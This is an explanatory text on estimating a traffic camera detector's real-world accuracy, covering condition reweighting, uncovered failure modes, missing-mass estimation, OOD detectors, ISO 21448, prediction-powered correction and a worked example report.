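This needs a count of road users for each condition, and enough test images of each class. With 500 test images, 50 are of motorcycles, so the standard error of the model's accuracy on motorcycles is 0.07.

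Class is only one of the things that change. Pedestrians in the rain carry umbrellas and pull up their hoods, and at night there may be fewer people in each image. Reweighting can correct for a different number of people if the test set includes both crowded and empty scenes. But it only changes how much each photograph counts, so it can't add umbrellas to a test set photographed entirely on dry days. The tester would have to add photographs that contain umbrellas before simulating the rain.

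Changes in content can also mislead a tester who has real images. Suppose she measures an accuracy of 0.656 on real dark images and 0.70 on simulated ones, and concludes that her simulated darkness is too mild. She makes it harsher until the two figures agree. Her estimate is now right for this site, but only because the extra darkness makes up for the difference in content. At a site with few motorcycles, she would underestimate model A's accuracy.

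### A comparison at the site

A fixed camera makes it fairly easy to separate these causes, because the background, lens and compression stay the same. To test the simulation of low light, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Collect and label daytime images and real dark images from the camera.
2. Apply the simulated darkness to the daytime images, with severities matched to those of the dark ones.
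3. Run the same copy of the model on both sets, in the same mode as in deployment.
4. Reweight the simulated results to the mix of road users in the dark images.
5. Compare the two accuracies.

An evaluator should test the same copy of the model on simulated and real images, because training the same network twice can give different results. *AegisBench* trained its YOLOv11 detector three times, and recall at the mildest level of darkness ranged from 0.184 to 0.234. If she compared two copies, she could mistake such a difference for a fault in the simulation.

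Suppose that model A correctly labels 70% of the artificially darkened images and 62% of the real dark ones. Reweighting the artificially darkened images to match the mix of road users in the real ones lowers the 70% to 65.6%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the 8-point gap. The other 3.6 points come from the physics, the processing, or changes in content that the classes don't capture.

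With 500 independent images in each set, the standard error of that remaining difference is about 0.034, so the difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 in each, the standard error would be 0.017, and the same difference would be just over two standard errors. If the tester only wants to correct the total accuracy at this site, comparing it directly with accuracy on a random sample of field images may take fewer labels. The comparison by condition is worth the extra work when she wants to use the same simulation for another camera or a future season.

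## Failure modes missing from the test set

A comparison at the site can correct only the conditions that the tester thought to include. Suppose condensation forms inside the camera's housing on cold mornings and spoils 5% of the images at the day site, and no condition in the test represents it. Those images are the uncovered share, $u = 0.05$.

Reweighting can't help, because there are no test results for misted images to reweight. The estimate depends on how she treats the missing 5%. If the weights of the tested conditions add up to 0.95 and she leaves them that way, model A's estimate drops from 0.916 to 0.870, as though the model got every misted image wrong. If she rescales them to add up to one, the estimate is 0.916 again, which assumes that the model is as accurate on misted images as on the average tested image. She may make this assumption without noticing, for example by telling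 the people who label the log to skip any image that fits no condition. If the model's accuracy on misted images is 0.40, its accuracy at the site is 0.890, and the rescaled estimate is 0.026 too high.

### Where the missing cases come from

Some cases are missing even though the tester knows about them. She may have left out fog because it was too rare, had no way to simulate the spray behind a lorry, or tested rain and darkness separately but never together. She can at least estimate how common these cases are by counting them in the deployment log.

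Some conditions are missing from the test set because the person who listed the conditions to simulate didn't think of them. For example, a spider web across the lens may glow in headlights at night, or a shop across the road may install a glass front that reflects the evening sun into the camera. Mandoline has the same limitation because it can't weight by properties its user has overlooked.

In the remaining cases, the image is ordinary, but some part of the processing between the camera and the predicted label has changed since the test, such as the order of the colour channels or the stored weights. The test accuracies were then measured on a different system from the one now running.

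### Deployment faults

In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults of this last kind in four public models: two classifiers, a model that assigns a class to every pixel, and an object detector.

| Place | Examples of planted faults |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Colour channels in reverse order, inverted colours, image turned by 90° |
| Stored weights | Axes in the wrong order, flipped kernels, reset normalization statistics, rows overwritten with noise |
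| Reading the output | Class numbers shifted by one, box coordinates in the wrong order |

A model with such a fault still runs and returns plausible outputs. In the study, the damage ranged from slight to almost total. Four faults in a vision transformer lowered its accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points. Flipping the kernels of one layer in the detector lowered average precision by 5 points in one trial and 9 in another, and flipping those of six layers lowered it from 0.38 to 0.08. Reversing the colour channels lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at least a tenth in most trials, but the pixel-labelling model lost at most 8% of its score.

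These figures don't measure how much a typical fault lowers the score. Where a fault's strength was adjustable, Li and colleagues usually raised it until the score fell by about 15%, and they later deliberately added milder faults. All the faults were synthetic, and the study didn't measure how often such faults occur in real systems. An AI assistant ran the experiments and drafted the paper.

Unlike bad weather, a deployment fault can affect every image from the moment it appears. If a software update reverses the colour channels and the town takes 18 days to notice, about 5% of the year's images will have a fault that the test set doesn't include. Reviewing the stored images may not reveal the fault, because the camera may save each one before the faulty step. Measuring accuracy on field images reveals only large faults. With 400 labelled images and an accuracy of 0.916, the standard error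 is 0.014, so a drop of two percentage points could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues found the same limit. They gave each model to a Claude Opus 5.5 agent, which could read and edit the weights and run the model on a few hundred labelled images, but had no original copy for comparison. The agents repaired 123 of the 162 faulty models and made no changes to the 21 sound ones. The agents missed the fault in 12 models, all of which lacked a reliable record of what their internal signals should look like.

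The training statistics stored for batch normalization can serve as such a record. If $v_{\ell,c}$ is the stored variance of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$ and $\hat v_{\ell,c}$ is the variance on deployment images, the deviation of the layer is

$$d_\ell = \operatorname{median}_c\left|\log\frac{\hat v_{\ell,c}}{v_{\ell,c}}\right| .$$

The fault is probably at the first layer where this number jumps. Darkness and fog also shift the signals, so the tester should use clear daytime images. The stored statistics can also be misleading. They didn't match the detector's own signals, and updating them with deployment images cut a fault-free copy's average precision from 0.38 to about 0.12.

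The town's tester has an easier option, which Li and colleagues recommend trying first. She keeps the copy of the model she tested, runs the same fifty raw camera files through it and the deployed system, and compares the class scores. Because the images are identical, sampling error does not affect the comparison, and even a fault that lowers accuracy by one point should change many of the scores. She should repeat the comparison after every update.

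### How far the uncovered images can move the accuracy

The true deployment accuracy is $A = (1-u)R + u\,r_u$, where $R$ is the accuracy on covered images and $r_u$ the accuracy on uncovered ones. Nobody has measured $r_u$, but it can't be below 0 or above 1, so

$$(1-u)R \;\le\; A \;\le\; (1-u)R + u .$$

The distance between the bounds is always $u$, however good the model is. The tester puts in her estimate of 0.916 for $R$. If the town requires an accuracy $T$, she can also solve for the accuracy that the model needs on the uncovered images:

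$$r_u \;\ge\; \frac{T-(1-u)R}{u} .$$

For model A at the day site and a requirement of 0.90, this gives:

| Uncovered share | Lower bound | Upper bound | Accuracy needed on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.907 | 0.917 | None |
| 0.02 | 0.898 | 0.918 | 0.116 |
| 0.05 | 0.870 | 0.920 | 0.596 |
| 0.10 | 0.824 | 0.924 | 0.756 |

If the uncovered share is at most 1.7%, the model meets the requirement even if it gets every uncovered image wrong. These bounds treat 0.916 as exact. If we instead use the interval calculated earlier for sampling error, 0.897 to 0.935, the range at $u = 0.05$ widens to 0.852–0.938.

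The choice between the two models is more sensitive to the uncovered images. Model A's accuracy is 0.0144 higher than model B's on covered images. On uncovered images, either model could be always right while the other is always wrong. With $u = 0.05$, the overall difference could therefore be anywhere from 0.036 in B's favour to 0.064 in A's. The bounds guarantee that A is more accurate overall only if the uncovered share is below 1.4%.

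### Estimating the uncovered share

To estimate $u$, people can review a random sample of field images and mark those that fit no tested condition. If 20 of 400 independent images fit none, the estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.011. Reviewers don't have to know what is wrong with an image, so the count includes conditions that nobody has named.

If they find no uncovered image at all, the share could still be above zero. The chance of finding none among 400 images is $(1-u)^{400}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

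$$u = 1-0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.0075 .$$

The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of images. At this limit, model A's accuracy would be at least 0.909, so it would meet the requirement even if it got every image of a kind the test set doesn't cover wrong.

The calculation is valid only if the tester fixed her list of conditions before the review. Suppose the reviewers instead find six odd images, each with a different cause, and she adds six conditions to her test. Every image in the sample now fits a condition, but she can't claim a limit of 0.75%, because she fitted the list to these images. She needs the total share of deployment images whose conditions did not occur in the sample, which statisticians call the missing mass.

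Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good–Turing estimator is the number of labels seen exactly once, $K_1$, divided by the number of images:

$$\hat M = \frac{K_1}{n} = \frac{6}{400} = 1.5\% .$$

To see why this works, take each image out of the sample in turn and ask whether its label still occurs among the other 399. For the six odd images it doesn't, so 6 of 400 images would have come as a surprise. More formally, a label with probability $p_j$ occurs exactly once with probability $n\,p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all labels and dividing by $n$ gives

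$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K_1}{n}\right] = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1},$$

which is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ images.

The estimated uncovered share is still 1.5% after the tester adds her six conditions. This makes sense if the site has many rare conditions. If there are 150, each occurring in one image in 10,000, they make up 1.5% of all images, and a sample of 400 contains about six of them. Simulating those six reduces the uncovered share only to 1.44%. Even if she reviewed 10,000 images and simulated every condition in them, about 0.55% of images would remain uncovered.

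With a long tail of rare conditions, both calculations are still correct, but the uncovered share shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. Neither number provides information about a particular rare condition. A condition that occurs in one image in 200 has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 400.

The estimate of 1.5% is also rough, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, because it is based on only six labels. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), for some distributions the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass doesn't approach one as the sample grows. A guarantee that holds for any distribution is much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates one such guarantee, that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2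 n}$. For 400 images and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 8.7 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers label. If three of the six odd images show a web, a leaf and a smear of bird droppings, one reviewer may give them three different labels and another may label them all "something on the lens". The first would count six labels seen once and the second only three, which halves the estimate. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces labels with distances, so that an image counts as new if no other image in the sample is close to it. The tester would then have to choose how close counts as close, which is also a decision about how finely to distinguish the images.

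Both calculations assume that the images are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A spider web may hang in front of the lens for three days and appear in dozens of images. Its label is then not counted among those seen once, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too low. If the 400 images come from 40 days and most uncovered conditions last all day, the sample is equivalent to about 40 independent observations, and the zero-event upper limit rises from 0.75% to 7.2%. The tester should therefore take only a few images per day, over many days.

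Conditions that change after sampling are harder to deal with, because a sample from last year can't contain this year's roadworks, new scratches on an ageing lens cover or the next faulty update. The 0.75% limit applies only to the period of the sample, and the tester has to repeat the review to extend it.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

Finding rare images by random review is slow. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that scores how unlike the training data an image is. The simplest kind uses the model's highest class probability, on the assumption that a model is less confident about unfamiliar images. Another computes an energy from the model's raw class scores $f_i(x)$,

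$$E(x) = -\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)},$$

which should be lower for familiar images.

Suppose that a detector flags 60% of the uncovered images and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 field images with an uncovered share of 5%, it flags 300 uncovered images and 475 covered ones. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 39 uncovered images. But the detector misses the other 200 uncovered images, and the tester can't correct for these misses as she did with the low-light detector, because she can't measure a detector's sensitivity to conditions she has never seen. She also has to review a random sample of the unflagged images.

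The 60% is invented, and recent research gives little basis for a real figure, mainly because most OOD detectors have a different purpose. According to *OODBench* (2026), the field has traditionally looked for new classes, such as a horse when the model knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A cyclist in an untested kind of fog is a known class under changed conditions. Some benchmarks treat such images as normal, so a detector can score well on them and still be useless for finding fog. In the "full-spectrum" tests described by *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), flagging the foggy cyclist counts as an error. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at full strength to images of both known and new classes, so corruption alone can't help the detector tell them apart.

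*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how easily detectors confuse photographs of new classes with unusual pictures of known ones, including artworks and sketches. Fourteen existing detectors separated the two with an AUC between 49.8% and 69.0%, and the paper's own method reached about 80%. The AUC here is the chance that a detector scores a random image of a new class as more unfamiliar than a random unusual picture of a known class, so guessing gives 50%. A low AUC isn't necessarily bad for the tester, who wants to find both kinds of image, but it doesn't show whether the detectors would flag both or neither.

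There is less evidence on how detectors perform when only the conditions change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) claims to be the first comprehensive test of current detectors on such changes, but it used detectors tuned to find new classes. *TASTE* (2026) found that performance varied substantially with the type of corruption and the kind of shift. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch condensation on a camera window.

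The model's training data may also include conditions that the test set lacks. If the supplier trained the town's model on images of foggy streets, a detector based on that model may not flag fog, even though the tester has never measured the model's accuracy in fog. She could instead fit a detector to her own test images, so that it flags images that differ from them.

Both detectors described above miss some deployment faults. For example, if the software shifts the class numbers by one, it may report every pedestrian as a cyclist without changing the highest probability or the energy.

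### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Car makers have the same problem with higher stakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, deals with systems that are dangerous although nothing in them is broken, because their specification or performance isn't good enough. It leaves electronic and software faults to ISO 26262, so glare from a new shop front would fall under one standard and a faulty update mostly under the other. ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448. The standard doesn't apply to a roadside camera, but its treatment of unknown cases carries over well. (In October 2025, ISO marked it for revision.)

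*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and reduce it where necessary. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence". The number of unknown scenarios matters less than how often they occur and how much harm they do.

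The standard doesn't prescribe a single way to show this. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods, including randomly varying the details of scenarios, exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. Before release, the developer must also set up a process for monitoring the system in the field, in case new hazards appear or the environment changes.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance between them. If unjustified braking follows a Poisson distribution, a test fleet has to drive about three times that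 distance without any unjustified braking to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. This is the same arithmetic as 3 divided by 400. If human drivers averaged one such collision per million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres.

Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to shorten these tests and concluded that none fully replaces driving on real roads. For highly automated cars, the required distances become infeasible. The town is better off because it can collect thousands of images in a few days, and a wrong label does less harm than a car braking on a motorway. It can also use the standard's main idea of limiting the total effect of unknown cases rather than trying to list them all.

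### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A range from 0.870 to 0.920 seems wide after so much careful measurement, and it doesn't settle whether model A meets the requirement or which model is better. The lower bound is also implausible for most causes, since a model rarely gets every misted or foggy image wrong.

The tester can narrow the range with an assumption about $r_u$. If she assumes that model A is right on at least half of the uncovered images, and no more accurate on them than on clean ones, the range becomes 0.895 to 0.918. If she assumes that its accuracy on them is at least its low-light accuracy of 0.70, the lower bound is 0.905 and the model passes. The rescaled estimate of 0.916 also rests on an unstated assumption that $r_u = 0.916$.

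An assumption about the uncovered conditions can be wrong. A detector with six flipped layers keeps only a fifth of its average precision, and a camera with a leaf over its lens shows no road users. It is therefore better to split the uncovered share and make a separate assumption for each part. Suppose the uncovered 5% consists of 3% condensation, 0.5% blocked lenses and 1.5% conditions nobody has seen yet. The tester collects some real misted images and measures an accuracy of 0.75, which adds 0.0225 to the lower bound of 0.870. She counts the model as wrong on every blocked image and assumes nothing about the unseen conditions. The model's overall accuracy is then between 0.893 and 0.908, and it meets the requirement if it is right on at least 49% of the images from the unseen conditions.

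If the town doubts that figure, reviewing more field images may help more than further simulation, because the estimate of 1.5% is based on only six images.

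## Checking, correcting and reporting the estimate

The people who review field images for unknown conditions can also label the road users in them. The tester can then compare the model's answers with these labels to measure its accuracy at the site without simulating anything.

### What a random sample tests

If she draws the images at random from everything the camera takes, dark and rainy images appear as often as they do in deployment, so she doesn't need weights. The darkness and rain are real rather than simulated, and the sample includes misted images even if her simulated test doesn't. The share of correct answers is therefore an unbiased estimate of deployment accuracy. The difference between it and the simulated estimate reflects all four sources of error at once: too few test images, wrong weights, unrealistic simulation and uncovered conditions. She can't tell from this difference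 how much each source contributes, and errors that cancel out in the simulated estimate stay hidden.

For a 95% interval of plus or minus $h$, she needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,A(1-A)}{h^2}$$

independent images. At an accuracy near 0.88, that is about 450 images for ±0.03, about 1,000 for ±0.02 and about 4,100 for ±0.01. If she takes five frames from each clip and their results have a correlation of 0.5, she needs three times as many.

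People should label the images without seeing the model's answers, because it's easy to accept a suggested label. Some images will be too dark or smeared for anyone to label. Leaving them out would raise the measured accuracy, since the model probably fails on many of them. Labellers can often tell what passed the camera by looking at the frames just before and after. If some images remain unlabelled, the tester can bound their effect on the accuracy as she did for uncovered images.

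### The difference correction

Suppose that people label 200 random images from the day site and sort them by condition. Model A gets 176 right, an accuracy of 0.88. The tester can also work out how many correct answers her simulated accuracies predict for these particular images:

| Condition | Images | Correct answers predicted | Correct answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 150 | 142.5 | 141 |
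| Low light | 16 | 11.2 | 9 |
| Motion blur | 8 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Rain | 16 | 13.6 | 13 |
| None of these | 10 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Total | 200 | 182.9 | 176 |

For the ten images that fit no condition, she uses the overall estimate of 0.916. The predicted accuracy is then 182.9/200, or 0.914. This is close to 0.916, so the mix of conditions in the sample roughly matches her weights. Most of the gap between 0.914 and 0.88 must come from within the conditions, from the uncovered images or from chance.

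She can use the gap to correct her estimate. Let $z$ be 1 if the model is right on a field image and 0 if it's wrong, and let $g$ be the accuracy she predicts for that image from its condition. Since $z = g + (z-g)$ for every image, the same holds on average:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[z-g].$$

The average of $g$ over all the site's images is the deployment-weighted estimate. The average of $z-g$ is the error of the predictions, which she can measure on the $n$ labelled images. If image $i$ has condition $k(i)$, the corrected estimate is

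$$\hat A_{\text{corr}} = \sum_k \hat w_k\hat a_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i-\hat a_{k(i)}\big) = 0.916 + (0.880-0.914) = 0.882.$$

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Machine learning researchers have recently used the name prediction-powered inference for a wider class of methods, and Fogliato and colleagues point out that the two coincide when the quantity being estimated is an average. The correction works even if the simulation is badly wrong. If every predicted accuracy were 0.05 too high, both 0.916 and 0.914 would rise by 0.05, and the corrected estimate would still be 0.882.

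The errors cancel only if the tester uses the same method to assign conditions to the images that determine the weights and to the labelled sample. If she uses a detector for the first and people for the second, the detector's mistakes remain in the result. She also can't apply the correction of −0.034 to the night site, where the mix of conditions is different. If she uses these 200 images to adjust her simulation, she needs new ones to check it.

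### Why the correction adds so little precision

If the weights come from $N$ other images, the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat A_{\text{corr}}) = \frac{\text{Var}(z-g)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{N}.$$

The variance of $z$ is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. If the simulation is wrong by the same amount in every condition, differences between conditions account for only 0.0055 of this, leaving 0.1001. With 200 labelled images and a very large $N$, the standard error is then 0.022, compared with 0.023 for the field sample alone. This small advantage disappears if the weights come from only 200 images.

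Condition explains so little because it doesn't distinguish between images taken under the same condition. By the simulated figures, 48% of model A's failures at the day site occur on clean images. The tester predicts 0.95 for every clean image, so her prediction doesn't show which ones the model gets wrong.

The corrected estimate is therefore almost the same as the field accuracy, in value and in precision. Correcting the simulated estimate removes its bias but adds random error. The simulated estimate had a standard error of 0.0097, and if its unknown bias is smaller than about 0.02, it will typically be closer to the truth than the corrected one. The observed gap of 0.034 is about 1.5 standard errors, so the tester can't tell whether the bias is that small. It seems best to report both estimates.

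A predictor whose output varies from image to image can do better. If its predictions have a correlation $r$ with the actual results, and the tester scales them well and has a large log, the variance of the estimate falls to $1-r^2$ times its original value. Predictions based on condition alone have a correlation of about 0.23, so 200 labels give an estimate as precise as 211 labels would without predictions. With a correlation of 0.7, the equivalent would be 392 labels.

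The obvious candidate is the model's confidence in each answer. Fogliato and colleagues tested this when estimating the accuracy of CLIP. With raw confidence scores, the correction was more precise than the plain average on many tasks but much less precise on some. With scores calibrated on labelled images, it was always at least as precise. Grouping images by confidence before sampling gave similar gains, and doing both added almost nothing. They therefore recommend the correction mainly to people who have already labelled a plain random sample. They also warn that confidence may predict failures poorly on images unlike the training data. Many images from a roadside camera are of this kind.

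*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the correction that guards against bad predictors by multiplying every prediction by a number $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the predictions have no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$ they have their full effect. Any fixed value leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is smallest at

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(z,g)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(g)},$$

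which is zero if the predictions are unrelated to the results.

*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation of how the prediction rule affects error. With 200 labels, the plain estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.296. A perfect prediction rule reduced this to 0.113, and a crude one raised it to 0.309. When the rule was fitted to the same 200 labels without adjustment, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The tester should therefore calibrate confidence on separate images, or split her sample and use each half to calibrate for the other.

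*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for planning how many labels to collect, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative. With condition as the only predictor and a large log, the town would need about 427 labels instead of 451 for an interval of ±0.03.

### Which field images to label

The tester can also use confidence to choose the images. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight ways of doing this on nine small image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. Each method picked between 50 and 800 images from a large pool, and the researchers compared the resulting estimate with the accuracy on the whole pool. They repeated every run 30 times. The table gives the average number of wrong answers among 200 labelled images when the methods that need a measure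 of doubt used confidence:

| Method | How it picks images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRS | Purely at random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | To resemble the pool in the network's internal signals | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| GBS | Step by step from the confidence group that reduces the variance most | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| SSRS | More from large and varied confidence groups | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
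| SUPS | Doubtful images more often | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| RHC-S | Doubtful images more often, none twice | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| 2-UPS | Doubtful groups more often, then at random within the group | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | By following links from images already picked to doubtful ones | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

DeepEST and 2-UPS found many failures but gave the worst accuracy estimates, and the other methods were mostly similar. In one test on steering angles with 200 labels, the typical error (the root of the median squared error) was 4.2% for 2-UPS and 3.2% for DeepEST, compared with 0.4% for SSRS.

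A method that favours doubtful images has to give the others more weight afterwards, so a single mistake on one of those others can distort the estimate. Suppose the tester picks 200 images with probabilities proportional to doubt, defined as one minus confidence, and the average doubt is 0.08. A wrong answer on an image with a doubt of 0.4 then adds 0.08/(200 × 0.4) = 0.001 to the estimated error rate. If the doubt is only 0.001, the wrong answer adds 0.4, which lowers the estimated accuracy by 40 percentage points. Guerriero and colleagues saw such spikes with 2-UPS, while SUPS and RHC-S were steadier. Choosing half of the 200 images purely at random would limit the effect of any one mistake to 1 percentage point.

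The paper recommends SSRS for precise estimates, as it was among the best three methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. Random sampling was among the best three in 12, and its error was always smallest at the largest sample size, which wasn't true of every method. To balance precise estimates with finding many failures, the paper recommends SUPS or RHC-S.

They divided each classification dataset at random, so the images in the pool resembled the training images. A model's confidence may be a worse guide to its accuracy on images that differ more from the training images, such as those of a wet road at dusk. The town also wants to use its sample to check the weights, find conditions that the simulations don't cover, and compare two models that are unsure about different images. For all these purposes together, a plain random sample of a few hundred images is probably the best choice.

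### Estimates that need no labels

Labelling takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest is to average its confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated and averages 90%, the model should be right on about 90% of the images. But *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that detectors tend to become overconfident when the data change, which makes this estimate too high.

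Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a confidence cut-off instead. Suppose model A is right on 95% of the labelled clean images. The tester finds the confidence level that 95% of those images exceed. If 88% of the field images exceed it, she estimates the field accuracy as 88%. Extreme confidence values affect this estimate less, but the method still assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way in the field as it did on the test images.

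A third approach estimates accuracy as the share of images on which two models agree. It fails when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that model A is right on 70% of dark images, models A and B are both right on 65%, and they give the same wrong label on 15%. They agree on 80% of the images, so the estimate for A is 10 percentage points too high.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested these methods on 18 collections of shifted images. The average errors, in percentage points, include the following:

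| Test images | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated corruptions | 14.2 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100, simulated corruptions | 21.3 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 8.1 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, natural variants | 5.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Mean over all 18 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 14.9 |

Their own method, which uses CLIP as an additional check, had a mean error of 6.5 points, but it did worse than ATC (4.8 points) on ImageNet's simulated corruptions. No method was best in every case, and a tester without labels can't tell which one suits her site.

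At an accuracy of 0.88, an estimate from nine randomly chosen labelled images is off by about 8.3 points on average, roughly the same as ATC's mean error. Even ATC's good result on ImageNet's corruptions is only as precise as an estimate from about 100 labelled images, and the town can label that many.

A change in the mix of classes can also make the estimate less accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate confidence separately for each class and combine several estimates. Across 197 shifts in three classification tasks, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. But when they tested a classifier only on the two classes that had been rarest in its training data, the error was 27.0 points with ordinary calibration and 21.7 with class-specific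 calibration. They state that, in general, accuracy can't be determined from unlabelled data without further assumptions, and they recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe.

Weighting by condition also needs no field labels, and it can fail in a similar way. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave. When customers really became less active, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to within 0.01. When a data fault instead set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, the error was 0.16, while assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of only 0.09. A method designed for data faults did poorly when customers' behaviour really changed, and neither method worked when both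 changes happened together. At the roadside, a broken exposure control could produce dark images at noon. A detector would count them as low light, and the tester would give them the accuracy she had measured for dusk.

Label-free estimates are more useful for signalling when to label a new sample. If the share of images below the ATC cut-off rises from 12% to 20% within a week, for example, the tester has a good reason to label one. The tester can also use confidence as the predictor in the difference correction, which uses the labelled images to remove its bias.

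### The average and the worst condition

A leaf or a thick layer of dirt blocks the lens in 0.5% of the day site's images. The model is wrong on all of them, but this lowers the average by less than 0.005. A supplier who improves accuracy on clean images by one percentage point adds 0.008 to the average, so it would rise even if the errors on blocked images were new.

The two changes aren't equivalent for the town. Errors on clean images are scattered over the year, and a cyclist missed in one frame may be recognised in the next, but a blocked lens stays blocked from frame to frame. If the camera runs for ten hours a day, 0.5% of the year is about 18 hours, perhaps on two consecutive days, during which it recognises nobody. If the town uses the camera to give pedestrians more time at a crossing, all of them lose that extra time during those hours. A partial failure can also be serious, because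 missing a pedestrian can matter far more than mistaking a car for a van.

The town should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each condition as well as for the average. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose a way to choose these minimums in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They showed altered photographs to about 2,000 people and estimated how strong each of eight alterations could become before people recognised fewer cars. Up to that strength, they require the model to be at least as accurate as it is on the original images. For simulated frost, the strength limit was a visual change of 0.84 on the 0-to-1 scale that Shen and colleagues later used.

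This rule is strict enough that Model A, with 0.95 on clean images and 0.70 in low light, would fail it if people could still recognise road users at the darkness levels in the test. The rule is also based on what people can see and doesn't account for how much harm an error does, so the town may want a lower limit for harmless confusions and a higher one for missed pedestrians. Where no model can reach the limit, as with a blocked lens, the camera needs to detect the condition and report that its images are unusable.

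A random field sample is too small to check these limits. Model A was right on 9 of the 16 dark images, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 0.33 to 0.77. The tester should label extra images chosen at random within each condition that matters, and keep them out of the overall average unless she reweights them.

### A filled-in report

For model A at the day site, the report could start with the conditions. The weights are shares of the covered images:

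| Condition | Weight | Simulated accuracy | Correct in the field sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.95 | 141 of 150 |
| Low light | 0.08 | 0.70 | 9 of 16 |
| Motion blur | 0.04 | 0.80 | 6 of 8 |
| Rain | 0.08 | 0.85 | 13 of 16 |
| Uncovered | – | Not tested | 7 of 10 |

A second table gives the results and their limits:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the weights | 200 other field images, sorted by hand, October 2025 to September 2026 |
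| Simulated test | 500 different photographs per condition |
| Simulated estimate | 0.916, interval 0.897 to 0.935 for sampling error only |
| Corrected estimate | 0.882, interval 0.836 to 0.928, from 200 labelled field images |
| Uncovered share | 5%, from 20 of 400 images: condensation 3%, blocked lens 0.5%, unknown 1.5% |
| Worst tested condition | Low light |
| Worst known condition outside the test | Blocked lens, no correct answers expected |
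| Requirement of 0.90 | Not shown to be met |
| Weights expire | 30 September 2027, or earlier after a relevant change |

The report should also define each condition, for example by stating how many stops of darkening count as low light, and identify the exact versions of the model and camera software. Otherwise nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a later update has made the estimate obsolete.

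Model A would have appeared to meet the requirement based on the simulated estimate alone. The corrected interval extends above and below 0.90, so the town can't tell whether the model passes. If the true accuracy is 0.882, the town would need about 1,300 field images to establish that it is below 0.90.

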